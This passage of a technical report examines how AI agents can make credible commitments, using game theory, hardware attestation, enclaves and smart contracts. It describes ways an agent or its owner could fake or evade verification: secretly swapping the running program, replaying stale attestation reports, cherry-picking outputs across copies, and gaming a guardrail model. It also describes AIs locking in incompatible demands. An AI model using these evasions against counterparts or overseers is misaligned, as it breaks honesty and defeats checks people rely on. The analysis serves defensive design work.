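If the owner announces the bonus of 15 and the rival responds by making 15 units, the owner's most profitable quantity is 22.5 units, which earns 506 instead of 450. The owner and manager can therefore gain 56 between them by secretly cancelling the bonus. A rival who understands this will ignore the announcement and make 20 units, as if there were no manager.

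This can happen even if the owner doesn't lie at the start. The rival may have read a genuine signed contract, but the owner and manager can rewrite it afterwards, and both have a reason to do so. In 1995, Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard studied contracts that owners announce publicly and can then renegotiate in secret.

Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract outsiders never see cannot commit anyone if everyone knows both that some contract solves the usual problems between owner and manager and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to typically fail. A contract may then contain terms that the owner needs for internal reasons, such as motivating the manager or sharing risk, and these terms can commit the manager as a side effect.

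A counterpart with no evidence about the running program should rely only on wrapper terms that the owner would want anyway. For example, a seller needs a minimum price to stop a faulty model from selling goods for 1, so a buyer can reasonably expect a minimum without seeing the code. A price cap of 100 is harder to believe if the seller could profitably charge 120.

### Seeing a commitment through noise

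Most counterparts will have some evidence, but it may occasionally be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a slight chance of error eliminates the benefit of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
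| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays C, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to C is also C, so both get 4. If the leader can visibly commit to S, the follower's best reply is S, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move with a small probability ε. If the follower expects the leader to play S for certain, it treats any sighting of C as an error and plays S whatever it sees. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so playing S for certain cannot be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomises, is for both to play C. This is true whether the error rate is one in ten or one in a million.

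In *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, Kim considers this too strict. In one example, a worker's output equals the worker's effort with probability 0.9999 and is otherwise one unit lower. Under the standard theory, an employer who expects a certain effort and sees output one unit lower must still believe that the worker made that effort. Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect that the worker made less effort. If followers may abandon their expectations after a sufficiently unlikely signal, the leader's advantage returns.

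#### The reply from mixed strategies

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding strategies that randomise. When the noise is small, the example also has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome. The leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower plays S after seeing S, and after seeing C it plays S with probability

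(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

The leader's occasional use of C gives the follower a reason to pay attention. After seeing C, the follower considers a real C and a false signal equally likely, so it is willing to randomise. The chance of being caught in turn makes the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader's average payoff works out as follows:

| Chance of a wrong signal (ε) | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after seeing C | Leader's average payoff |
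|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

Above 25%, this equilibrium does not exist. Below 25%, there is also a mixed equilibrium where the leader plays S with probability only ε, so the players are not guaranteed to reach the better one.

Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose between equilibria selects the one near the commitment outcome. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) models players who learn or imitate instead of reasoning, and its results are less favourable. In most of its models, the population can settle on C, and it does so in the long run if each role has more than 1/ε players (100 with 1% noise) and random changes of strategy are rare. Only the model where everyone continuously moves towards the best reply always led to S.

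People did better than this in the laboratory. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose S rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 of 20 to 14. This is clear evidence against the prediction that everyone plays C, although 14 of 20 (70%) is below the 90% that the mixed equilibrium predicts. *Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) found a more gradual effect in its experiments, with leaders gaining more when followers were more likely to see their moves.

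The mixed equilibrium does not preserve every commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) prove in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that for almost all payoffs, at least one commitment outcome survives small noise, even with many players. But Bhaskar (2009) describes games in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* where none survives, because the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

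#### When checking costs something

A counterpart may be able to get perfect evidence but have to pay for it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking removes the value of commitment. In the two-firm example, the leading firm has a single most profitable quantity, whatever the chance that the rival looks. The rival can work out this quantity, so it has no reason to pay to see it. But if the rival never looks, the leading firm gains nothing from moving first, and both firms make 20 units.

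In Bagwell's example, the leader can still get the full benefit of commitment because it has only two moves. Suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.1. The players are in equilibrium if the leader plays S 90% of the time, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. The leader gets 5 on average, the same as with full visibility. Counterparts who check wrappers at random would rely on the same effect, and their owners would have to accept that some commitments are false.

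#### What imperfect evidence means for a counterpart

Suppose a counterpart checks whether the published wrapper is the one running, and the check is wrong 1% of the time. Bagwell's argument implies that this accuracy is not enough, because a counterpart already certain that the wrapper is running will dismiss a failed check as a false alarm, and the owner can then safely run something else. In van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, the counterpart never becomes certain, so it takes a failed check seriously.

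A counterpart that is also a program can avoid this problem by fixing its response in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could bind itself to cooperate if the check passes and defect if it fails. If the check is wrong with probability ε, an agent that cooperates gets 3(1 − ε) on average and a secret defector gets 1 + 4ε, the same as it would get against a trained reader that wrongly accepts defectors at that rate. Cooperating is therefore better as long as ε is below 2/7, or about 29%. The counterpart must follow the rule even when it has strong evidence that a failed check is an error, and the agent must be able to see that it will.

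The counterpart may also need a reason to look at the evidence. According to Kim's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, a leader with private information can regain the advantage of moving first. For instance, a follower who does not know the leader's costs cannot predict the leader's move exactly, so it learns something from even a noisy observation.

A wrapper may reveal some of an agent's behaviour accurately and the rest not at all. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies this situation in security games, where an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's actions but not others. Similarly, a buyer who sees a price cap but not the model behind it can treat the cap as a commitment, but has to work out what price the seller would choose below the cap without any further commitment.

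### Committing before or after the other side

In Bagwell's example, the players know who moves first, but when two AI agents bargain, each may decide when to commit. In June 2026, DiGiovanni proposed a two-phase model of this situation. The first phase ends and the second begins at time T, the first moment when each agent knows the single program that the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain by credibly reporting their demands and their fallbacks if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out its fallback, which might be to leave the resource alone or start a conflict.

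Before T, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- **Commit to constraints on its program.** It can choose a complete program or only restrict its later choice, for example by handing the remaining decisions to a successor with particular goals.
- **Open or close an information channel.** The channel, such as a server that both sides trust, lets the agent learn whether the other has made a commitment.
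- **Prepare.** It can think through more strategies or develop new ways to make commitments.

In the model, agents may commit at different times and have inaccurate beliefs about each other, so they need not reach an equilibrium. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni acknowledges that both assumptions are nontrivial.

#### The race to lock in a demand

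In the agenda for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), DiGiovanni gives an example of badly timed commitments. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's. The demands add up to 120%, and neither AI can withdraw.

To see why an agent might take this risk, suppose that conflict leaves each side with 10% of the resource. An agent that waits accepts 40% if it finds that the other has locked in its demand. If both wait, they split the resource equally.

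| | Other locks in 60% | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent locks in 60%** | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| **Agent waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If the other agent locks in its demand with probability p, locking in gives an agent 60 − 50p on average, and waiting gives 50 − 10p. Locking in is better whenever p is below one quarter. If two agents each believe p is that low for the other, both will lock in their demands and get 10 each.

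Faster verification helps only if the agents don't move at the same moment. Suppose each agent locks in its demand at a random time within an hour, unless it has already seen the other's. If verification takes six minutes, there is a 19% chance that both lock in before seeing each other's demands. If it takes one minute, the chance is about 3%. But an agent that wants to be first has a reason to move at once, and if both do so, neither will see the other's demand in time, even if verification takes only one second.

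#### The case for moving early

An agent can benefit from committing first if its counterpart sees the commitment in time. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a leader who can commit to a possibly random strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous version of the game. Agents that wait to commit to SPIs might also lose the opportunity, because, as DiGiovanni notes, SPIs may be harder to agree on after one side has moved.

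An agent that commits late also has more time to act beforehand. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent might secretly change something in its environment before it makes itself readable, and that ruling this out would take considerable resources. For example, a seller could publish an honest pricing wrapper after promising its entire stock to someone else.

#### The case for waiting

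An agent that commits early relies on what it knows at the time. It may later learn that the other side would have accepted a better deal for both, or develop a more sophisticated program that could have avoided the conflict. In the table above, a mistaken lock-in loses 30 points, while a successful one gains 10.

Waiting is risky if the other side can exploit it. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet make it credible. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, expecting her to give way when she sees it. DiGiovanni suggests that Alice might close her information channel and show Bob that she has done so. Bob then has less reason to make the demand, because it cannot influence Alice if she doesn't see it. But if Bob closes his channel too, neither will know what the other has committed to, and they could again lock in incompatible demands.

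An agent could compromise by making a partial commitment. It could bind itself early to treat both sides by the same rules and decide on the numbers later, or commit first to the wrapper for a renegotiation program and add its demands afterwards. But partial commitments can hurt the agent. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study a leader who chooses one of several sets of actions and must later pick an action from that set. If the sets are ranges that don't overlap, such as prices up to 100 and prices above 100, the leader's payoff stays between what it would get by moving simultaneously and by committing fully. With other collections of sets, the leader can do worse than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

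### Letting the owner change the program

Once an agent has committed, its owner may want to revise the program. Suppose a seller publishes a wrapper that charges at most 100 for a part costing 80 to make. The part is worth 140 to a buyer who first has to spend 30 adapting its machinery. At a price of 100, the buyer gains 10 and the seller gains 20.

If the owner can replace the wrapper at any time, the wrapper does not commit the seller to anything, even if it was running when the buyer inspected it. The seller can wait until the buyer has spent the 30 on adapting its machinery and then charge 139. The buyer will still pay, because the part is worth 140 and the 30 is already gone, but it loses 29 overall. A buyer that foresees this will not adapt its machinery, and both sides lose the deal.

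A wrapper that nobody can replace avoids this problem but makes mistakes permanent. If the cost of making the part rises to 150, the seller loses 50 on every sale. The owner also could not fix a bug discovered later, such as a misplaced argument that lets a malformed model output bypass the cap.

Several rules lie between these extremes. They all require that the owner cannot secretly replace the program, which is a matter of technical control.

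| Rule for changes | What the counterpart can rely on | When the owner can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | Nothing after it has acted | Immediately |
| Expiry after 30 days | Deals that finish before the expiry date | At the end of the 30 days |
| Seven days' notice | Deals that finish within seven days, if no notice is pending | After seven days |
| Mutual consent | The program as written | When the counterpart agrees |
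| Never | The program as written | Never |

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date is easy to check because the counterpart only has to read it once. It protects deals that finish in time, but a buyer who needs ten days to adapt its machinery will wait for the next version if the current one is about to expire.

Expiry dates also limit the damage from a commitment race. Two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% for a month can try again when the month ends. But a short lock-in is a weaker bargaining tool. Suppose each side loses 1% of the resource per day of delay, and the two sides would split the resource equally after the lock-in expires. A counterpart that concedes immediately gets 40%, while one that waits d days for the lock-in to expire gets (50 − d)%. The counterpart will therefore wait out any lock-in shorter than ten days.

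#### Notice periods

A notice period lets the program run indefinitely while still allowing the owner to correct it fairly soon. The notice has to be at least as long as the time between the counterpart's first irreversible step and the agent's performance. If the buyer needs five days to adapt its machinery and receive the part, seven days' notice is enough. But if the seller gave notice four days ago, only three days remain, so the buyer must check for pending changes before it starts.

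Owners may find even seven days too long when a fault is costing them money. They could shorten the delay for changes that can only help the counterpart, such as lowering the cap. A change that leaves the worst-case guarantee intact could also take effect immediately, because the buyer relies on the cap rather than the particular text that enforces it. However, a counterpart that uses an exact-copy test would reject the corrected program until both sides had adopted it.

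#### Mutual consent

If changes require the counterpart's consent, the owner can't exploit the counterpart by changing the program. The parties can still correct some mistakes by paying for the change. If the cost of making the part rises to 150 and the seller still delivers it at 100, the buyer gains 40 and the seller loses 50. Both are better off if the seller pays the buyer 45 to cancel the sale. They could also write an exit fee of 40 into the program from the start. The seller would then pay to leave only when the part costs more than 140 to make, which is its value to the buyer.

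Consent is harder to get from many counterparts because each can hold out for a larger payment. It also has to come from the party that relies on the commitment. In the two-firm example, the owner and manager agreed to cancel the bonus, but the rival, which had cut its output because of the bonus, had no say.

A commitment that contains a threat can be weakened by allowing revisions, even if every revision requires the right party's consent. Suppose a program will start a costly conflict unless the other side accepts 40%. If the other side refuses, both may prefer to cancel the conflict and split the resource equally. A counterpart that expects this will refuse, so the threat no longer works. Allowing such revisions helps prevent destructive conflicts, but it can also undermine punishments that keep agents cooperating. An owner could therefore let the parties change prices and delivery terms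 by mutual consent, but not the response to a broken promise.

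## Proving that the declared program is the one running

A counterpart may approve of every line of a wrapper and still have no reason to believe the agent runs it. A signature from the agent's owner doesn't help much, because it shows who sent a message but not which software composed it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model on a tampered machine.

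An attestation report from the enclave where the wrapper runs is better evidence, but it helps only a counterpart who can connect it to source code they have read, and that takes several steps.

### From source code to signed report

In the earlier example, the seller's wrapper never charges more than 100. Before adapting its machinery, the buyer wants to know that this wrapper is running.

The buyer starts by reading the source code, which has to be complete. If the seller keeps part of it secret, the later steps can show that a particular program is running but not that it contains the cap. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, suggests that a language model inside an enclave could inspect secret code and release only a verdict. The buyer would then depend on that model's judgment, and a seller can learn to fool the model.

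Processors run compiled files, not source code, so the buyer has to confirm that the compiled file came from the declared source. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often produce different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date. The buyer then has to trust whoever compiled the program, who could have left out the cap.

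Next, the buyer computes a hash of its own build. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that have the same hash under a modern hash function, so this step usually fails only when the hash covers too little. If it covers the program but not a settings file that contains the cap, the seller can change the cap without changing the hash.

When the enclave starts, the hardware computes its own hash of what it loads, called the measurement. Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, also has registers that work as a log. Adding an item with hash h changes a register r to

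r ← H(r ‖ h)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software that loads later can add entries but can't remove earlier ones. The buyer takes the list of entries, repeats the calculation from zero and compares the results. But the measurement covers only what the system records. If the program later downloads and runs new code without recording it, or an attacker exploits a bug, the measurement stays the same.

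The processor signs the measurement with a key that the machine's owner should not be able to extract, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. The buyer can check the signature to rule out a report that the seller made up. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the enclave's design, an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and trust in the manufacturer. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined some attestation keys, and the chip makers responded that they had not designed these products to resist such attacks. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report for any program, so the buyer should also ask who has physical access to the machine.

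A genuine report can also be out of date. The seller could run the honest wrapper on Monday, save the report, and show it on Friday while running something else. The buyer therefore sends a new random number, or nonce, and accepts only a report that contains it. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, allows different arrangements for who creates and checks the nonce. Whoever creates it must make it unpredictable, because a seller who can guess it can prepare the report in advance.

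Even then, the buyer might be talking to a different program. The seller could forward the nonce to an enclave running the declared program, return its report, and let another program negotiate. To prevent this, the enclave creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and includes the public one in the report. The buyer then accepts only messages from the holder of the private key. Google Cloud offers software that ties an encrypted connection to an attested program in this way. The protection fails if the private key leaves the enclave.

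The buyer's checks amount to this:

```
def accept(report, nonce):
    return (signature_valid(report, manufacturer_key)
        and firmware_up_to_date(report)
        and report.measurement == measure(my_own_build)
        and report.data == hash(nonce, report.public_key))
```

The buyer can leave these checks to a specialist. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general model of who produces, passes on and evaluates such evidence on any make of processor.

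### Adding the learned components

A counterpart that relies on a worst-case guarantee doesn't need to know which network the wrapper calls. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system along these lines in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A public program passes an agent's inputs and outputs through a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content. The enclave measures this program before the developer loads the agent, which stays private. Each report includes a hash of the user's message and the agent's response, so the user can tell that the response came from the measured program.

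The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 tests, the report in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks caught every change. This confirms that the software compares the right values, but it doesn't test the enclave itself.

The private agent could still undermine the program from inside, for example by running commands in the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, which can't run as code. A wrapper that needs its own neural network can instead treat the weights as data and run the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment within the enclave.

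The paper also warns that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. One of its guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in its test, and a malicious developer can practise on the public guardrail until something harmful gets through. A price cap doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

#### Hashing the weights

If the model's choices matter to the counterpart, the owner can publish a hash of the weights without revealing them. The wrapper then loads only a file with that hash. This lets a counterpart confirm that the agent still uses the network it used last week, or that two agents use the same one. The hash also has to cover the prompt and settings, since these can change a model's behaviour as much as new weights can.

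The hash identifies the network but does not show how it behaves. A network that bargains honestly and one that cheats on every thousandth order both have hashes that look random. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, therefore attach test results to the hash:

1. The model's developer and an auditor each check that the enclave is genuine. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data. Neither sees the other's files.
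2. The enclave runs the tests and signs a report that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. It publishes this report in a log.
3. When a user later talks to the model, another enclave checks that the weights match the published hash. It then signs a report linking the user's prompt and the model's response to the audit.

Developers often compress a model to save memory, which changes its hash. Before the audit, the enclave can compress the model itself and certify that the smaller file came from the original.

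A counterpart could use such an audit to learn how often a model gave in to threats in staged negotiations, though the result has the usual limits of staged tests.

#### Measuring work on graphics processors

Large networks usually run on graphics processors, which early enclaves did not cover. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to cover AI chips, either with support built into the chip or with a bridge from an enclave on the main processor.

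Chips with built-in support for this kind of proof are now on sale. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell graphics processor leaves the factory with a signing key. A checking service examines the graphics processor's report together with the main processor's. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the system gets the key to decrypt a model only after passing this check. This mainly protects the model's owner from whoever runs the machine. To show a counterpart which model is running, the measured program still has to hash the weights before loading them.

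### What a valid report leaves open

Even if the buyer has verified that the wrapper with the price cap is running, the seller might still send a private email offering priority to anyone who pays 120. Attestation covers the program in the enclave, not its owner's other actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), on agents in supercomputing centres, proposes also attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job. That would help with any channel the system monitors, but not with an unmonitored email account.

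A seller can also run several copies of the same wrapper, each with a valid report. If only one part is left in stock, two copies could sell it to two different buyers without breaking the price cap. Copies also let the seller choose among random results. If the model asks for the full 100 in 10% of runs, a seller who runs 20 copies has an 88% chance of getting at least one offer of 100 to forward. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, include this kind of cherry-picking among the things an agent's host can do. If the buyer supplies the random seed and the model's other inputs are fixed, every copy must produce the same price.

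Inputs can be false even when the program is genuine. A wrapper that charges the delivery cost plus 10% will overcharge if the seller feeds it an inflated cost. Grigor and colleagues use notarised web connections to address part of this problem. A third party, the notary, takes part in the encryption without seeing the content, then signs a commitment to what the two sides exchanged. The agent can then prove that a figure came from a particular website without revealing passwords and other details, although the website's figure may still be wrong.

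The owner can also switch the machine off. Grigor and colleagues guarantee only that the responses that arrive are authentic, because a host can delay or suppress them. Attestation can therefore guarantee that the wrapper will never sign a contract above 100, but not that it will sign one at all. That difference matters a great deal to a buyer who has already paid for new machinery.

### Giving a program sole control of an account

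An owner can rule out some of these tricks by giving up the means to perform them. If an enclave creates a signing key and never releases it, only the enclave can sign with it, and counterparts can agree to recognise only messages signed with it as the agent's. If the key controls a wallet, the owner can't spend the same money elsewhere. A second copy of the program creates its own key, so counterparts can tell the copies apart unless the program allows enclaves to share keys.

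*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a commercial version of this arrangement. The service keeps the signing key in an enclave, so the agent never holds it, and signs only requests that meet a written policy. The policy is in effect a small commitment program that filters the agent's requests. The owner can still use other accounts, so the policy protects a counterpart only in dealings that must go through this account.

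#### The 2024 experiment by Nous Research and Flashbots

Accounts with passwords are harder to hand over than keys, because the previous owner may remember the password or reset it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how members of Nous Research, which develops AI models, and Flashbots gave a program sole control of an account on Twitter, now X. The agent, TEE_HEE, started on 29 October 2024 and ran in an Intel TDX enclave:

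1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated.
2. It logged in to the Twitter account, changed that password as well, and linked the account to the email address. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It produced an attestation report containing the account's name. Because the program did this only after changing the password, the report was evidence that it had taken over the account.
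4. It obtained a token for posting and began to tweet every 30 minutes.

The program also created the key to an Ethereum wallet inside the enclave.

The language model ran outside the enclave, although people sometimes describe this setup as a model running in an enclave. The enclave contained the agent's memory, main loop and credentials. It sent requests to the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI providers, and the developers stated that they trusted OpenRouter to pass the requests on faithfully. Someone who controlled the model's responses could have decided what the account posted without seeing the password. Twitter could still suspend the account.

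The chain back to the source code also had gaps. *truth of AI Agent*, by Phala, whose software ran the virtual machine, says that others could not yet fully reproduce its system image. In the published report, two boot registers contain only zeros, the value of a register with no entries. The settings file that named the program also contained secret access keys, so Phala used a zero-knowledge proof to show that the file had the right hash and named the right program.

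The developers kept some control. They could shut the machine down at any time, and after seven days the program would print the credentials so they could recover the account.

Within hours of the launch, a stranger created a cryptocurrency token called $TEE, and its nominal value soon reached $45 million. Phala argued that the attestation made it easy to verify that the token had no link to the agent. The attestation could show that the agent's program had not created the token, but not what its developers or anyone else did with their own wallets.

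#### Who can push updates

Many other agents with their own wallets followed. For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed thirteen people who had worked with such agents and studied ten public talks. One developer said that even he couldn't get into his agent's email or Twitter account. A manager at another company pointed out that the agents' models and much of their logic usually run on ordinary centralised services.

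Each software update changes the program's measurement, so the agent can keep its accounts only if some rule decides which new measurements may receive the old keys. The developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed listed three options: a single person's key, the signatures of several people, or a vote under the rules of an online organisation. Whoever controls this decision can replace the wrapper with one that ignores the price cap and still signs with the old key. The counterpart therefore has to inspect the update rule as well, and a notice period before an update protects a buyer only if the key system enforces it.

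Hu and colleagues also warn that locking a language model into an enclave may increase the harm from its errors, especially if it has no off switch. A commitment program could limit this risk by using fixed rules for irreversible actions and by letting a trusted group pause the program but not change its terms.

### Attested services in practice

Most current services use attestation to keep customers' prompts private, not to make commitments credible, but both uses rely on the same chain of evidence. In September 2026, the AI company Cohere announced a version of its Model Vault service that should prevent even Cohere from seeing customers' data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the company plans to publish the service's software so that independent auditors can check it. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors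 in Private Inference* that OpenAI is also testing private inference.

Outside checks have found weaknesses that a valid signature would not reveal. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) examined Venice, a service for which he wrote an encryption tool. He confirmed that its gateway checks the next machine's attestation and ties the connection to the attested key. But the gateway ran a development version of its system software and built its own code at startup instead of running a fixed file with a measured hash.

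*Is private inference real yet?* grades several services on points such as hidden access and notice before upgrades. In May 2026, it found that a group of models hosted by Phala started from an image that let the operator log in remotely. The script that set up this access was part of the measurement, so a customer who only compared hashes would have accepted it. Another provider, Tinfoil, got a better grade because its operator could not change any setting that affected the path of a customer's prompt.

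Miller also describes a test by the security researcher HD Moore, who planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. After the test revealed a breach or misuse, OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Prompts can also pass through systems outside an enclave, so this doesn't prove that an enclave failed. It suggests that even when a provider offers attestation, users still have reason to ask where else their data goes.

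#### What it costs

The cost depends mostly on whether the enclave contains only a small program or the whole network.

| System | What runs in protected hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail program (Jin and colleagues) | Guardrail code and agent software, with models outside | Steps take 25% to 38% longer; machine costs 18.5 times as much |
| Audited model (Schnabl and colleagues) | An 8-billion-parameter model on a main processor | 2.2 times the cost of the same number of cores without an enclave |
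| NVIDIA's own tests | A model on Blackwell graphics processors | Up to 98% of normal performance |

In Jin and colleagues' setup, the higher price comes mainly from the extra memory the enclave needs, but it is still only $0.19 an hour, or about $140 a month. Producing a report takes about a tenth of a second, and checking it takes 5 milliseconds. The expense and the delay are trivial for an agent that negotiates large contracts.

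Running a network on a main processor costs much more than running it on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report that their system costs 21.7 times as much, but that figure matches their prices for a main processor without an enclave. With the enclave, their price is $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for a graphics processor. They expect a version on suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps 5 times as much as ordinary use.

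That estimate may already be too pessimistic. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 that adds less than 10% to the graphics processor's running time. This excludes the slowdown from the protected hardware itself, and NVIDIA's 98% is a vendor's best case, so the actual slowdown is probably somewhat greater than either figure implies.

### Other ways to show what ran

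A counterpart who distrusts the chip makers has other options. The table shows roughly how much computation each one takes relative to running the program. The figures come from Grigor and colleagues, except the one for the third party.

| Method | Whom the counterpart has to trust | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The manufacturer and the enclave's design | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Trusted third party | That party | 1 time, plus its fee |
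| Replicated execution by N parties | An honest majority of them | N times |
| Repeating the run only after a dispute | An honest majority, and someone who will challenge a false result | 1 time if nobody objects |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software behind the proof | 100 to 10,000 times |

A trusted third party, such as Tennenholtz's shared computer, is the simplest choice. It can also hold a deposit or notice that a seller has promised the same part twice. But the agents have to agree on someone, who will then see the programs and perhaps their secrets. Jin and colleagues reject this option because no auditor is trusted on every platform, but their own system still requires trust in Amazon, which supplies both the enclave and the computer it runs on.

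With replicated execution, several parties run the same program and compare results, as on public ledgers. This suits a wrapper better than a large network, which would take a lot of computation to run many times and may not give exactly the same response each time. The parties can record the network's response once and repeat only the wrapper's part. But they all see the inputs, so this works poorly if the wrapper handles a secret such as a buyer's maximum price.

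A cryptographic proof can keep such secrets hidden. Grigor and colleagues note that proving a large model's calculations still takes far too much computation, since current systems handle only networks of roughly GPT-2's size. A wrapper is much smaller, and if it runs in a millisecond, the proof might take between 0.1 and 10 seconds.

Such a proof would show that the action is what the wrapper produces from a given model response. It wouldn't show which model the response came from, but a worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* objects that a proof about a piece of code gives no assurance that an agent is running that code. The seller can meet this objection by attaching a new proof to every offer, and the buyer can ignore offers without one.

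This works well for a price cap or an exact-copy test, but it doesn't work for a wrapper that decides by simulating its counterpart's neural network, because the proof would also have to cover that network.

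## Commitment programs on public ledgers

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep by running the same programs and agreeing on the results. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. If an agent's wrapper is a smart contract, a counterpart doesn't need a signed hardware report, because anyone can check its execution by repeating it.

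*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) describes smart contracts as arbitrary code that can store data and money and call other contracts. Anyone can inspect a contract's state at any time, so a counterpart can read the rules and see that the promised money is there. A contract's creator can't change how it runs after deploying it, unless the code allows updates.

Large neural networks have to run outside the ledger and send their outputs to it. A contract also can't observe the outside world, so it can withhold payment for a part but can't check whether the part arrived. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could use existing smart contracts as commitment devices with little modification, but only where a reliable digital source reports the relevant events.

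Even a contract that nobody can update is not completely irrevocable. In June 2016, an attacker drained about $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on the Ethereum ledger. The contract had followed its code, which did not do what its designers intended. Ethereum's developers then changed its software to repair the damage, and the ledger split in two.

### A deposit that makes defection unprofitable

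A contract can change the payoffs of a base game by holding deposits. Suppose two agents are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each locks 2.5 in a contract, which returns the money if the agent cooperates and destroys it if the agent defects:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

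Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Without deposits, defecting gains an agent at most 2 over cooperating, so any deposit above 2 is enough. The deposit penalizes defection but doesn't prevent it. If a faulty learned component chooses the action, it could still defect, leaving its owner with 2.5 and the counterpart with 0.

Both sides have to pay in, because a one-sided deposit fails for the same reason as an unconditional commitment to cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments to which players commit unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent can therefore make its deposit depend on the counterpart's contract:

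```
def at_deadline():
    other = ledger.contract_of(counterpart)
    if other.code == this.code and other.balance >= 2.5:
        active = True
    else:
        refund(owner)

def after_play():
    if active:
        if ledger.action_of(owner) == "cooperate":
            refund(owner)
        else:
            destroy(2.5)
```

If the other agent hasn't deployed and funded the same contract by the deadline, the first agent gets its money back and can defect as usual. Offering the deposit therefore costs only the ledger's fees, and if both agents offer one, each gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

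The last function works only if the agents' actions take place on the ledger. Otherwise, someone has to report them, and the reports may be wrong. If a report is wrong with probability γ, a cooperator loses its deposit D with that probability and a defector loses it with probability 1 − γ. Cooperating is then better only if

D > 2 / (1 − 2γ)

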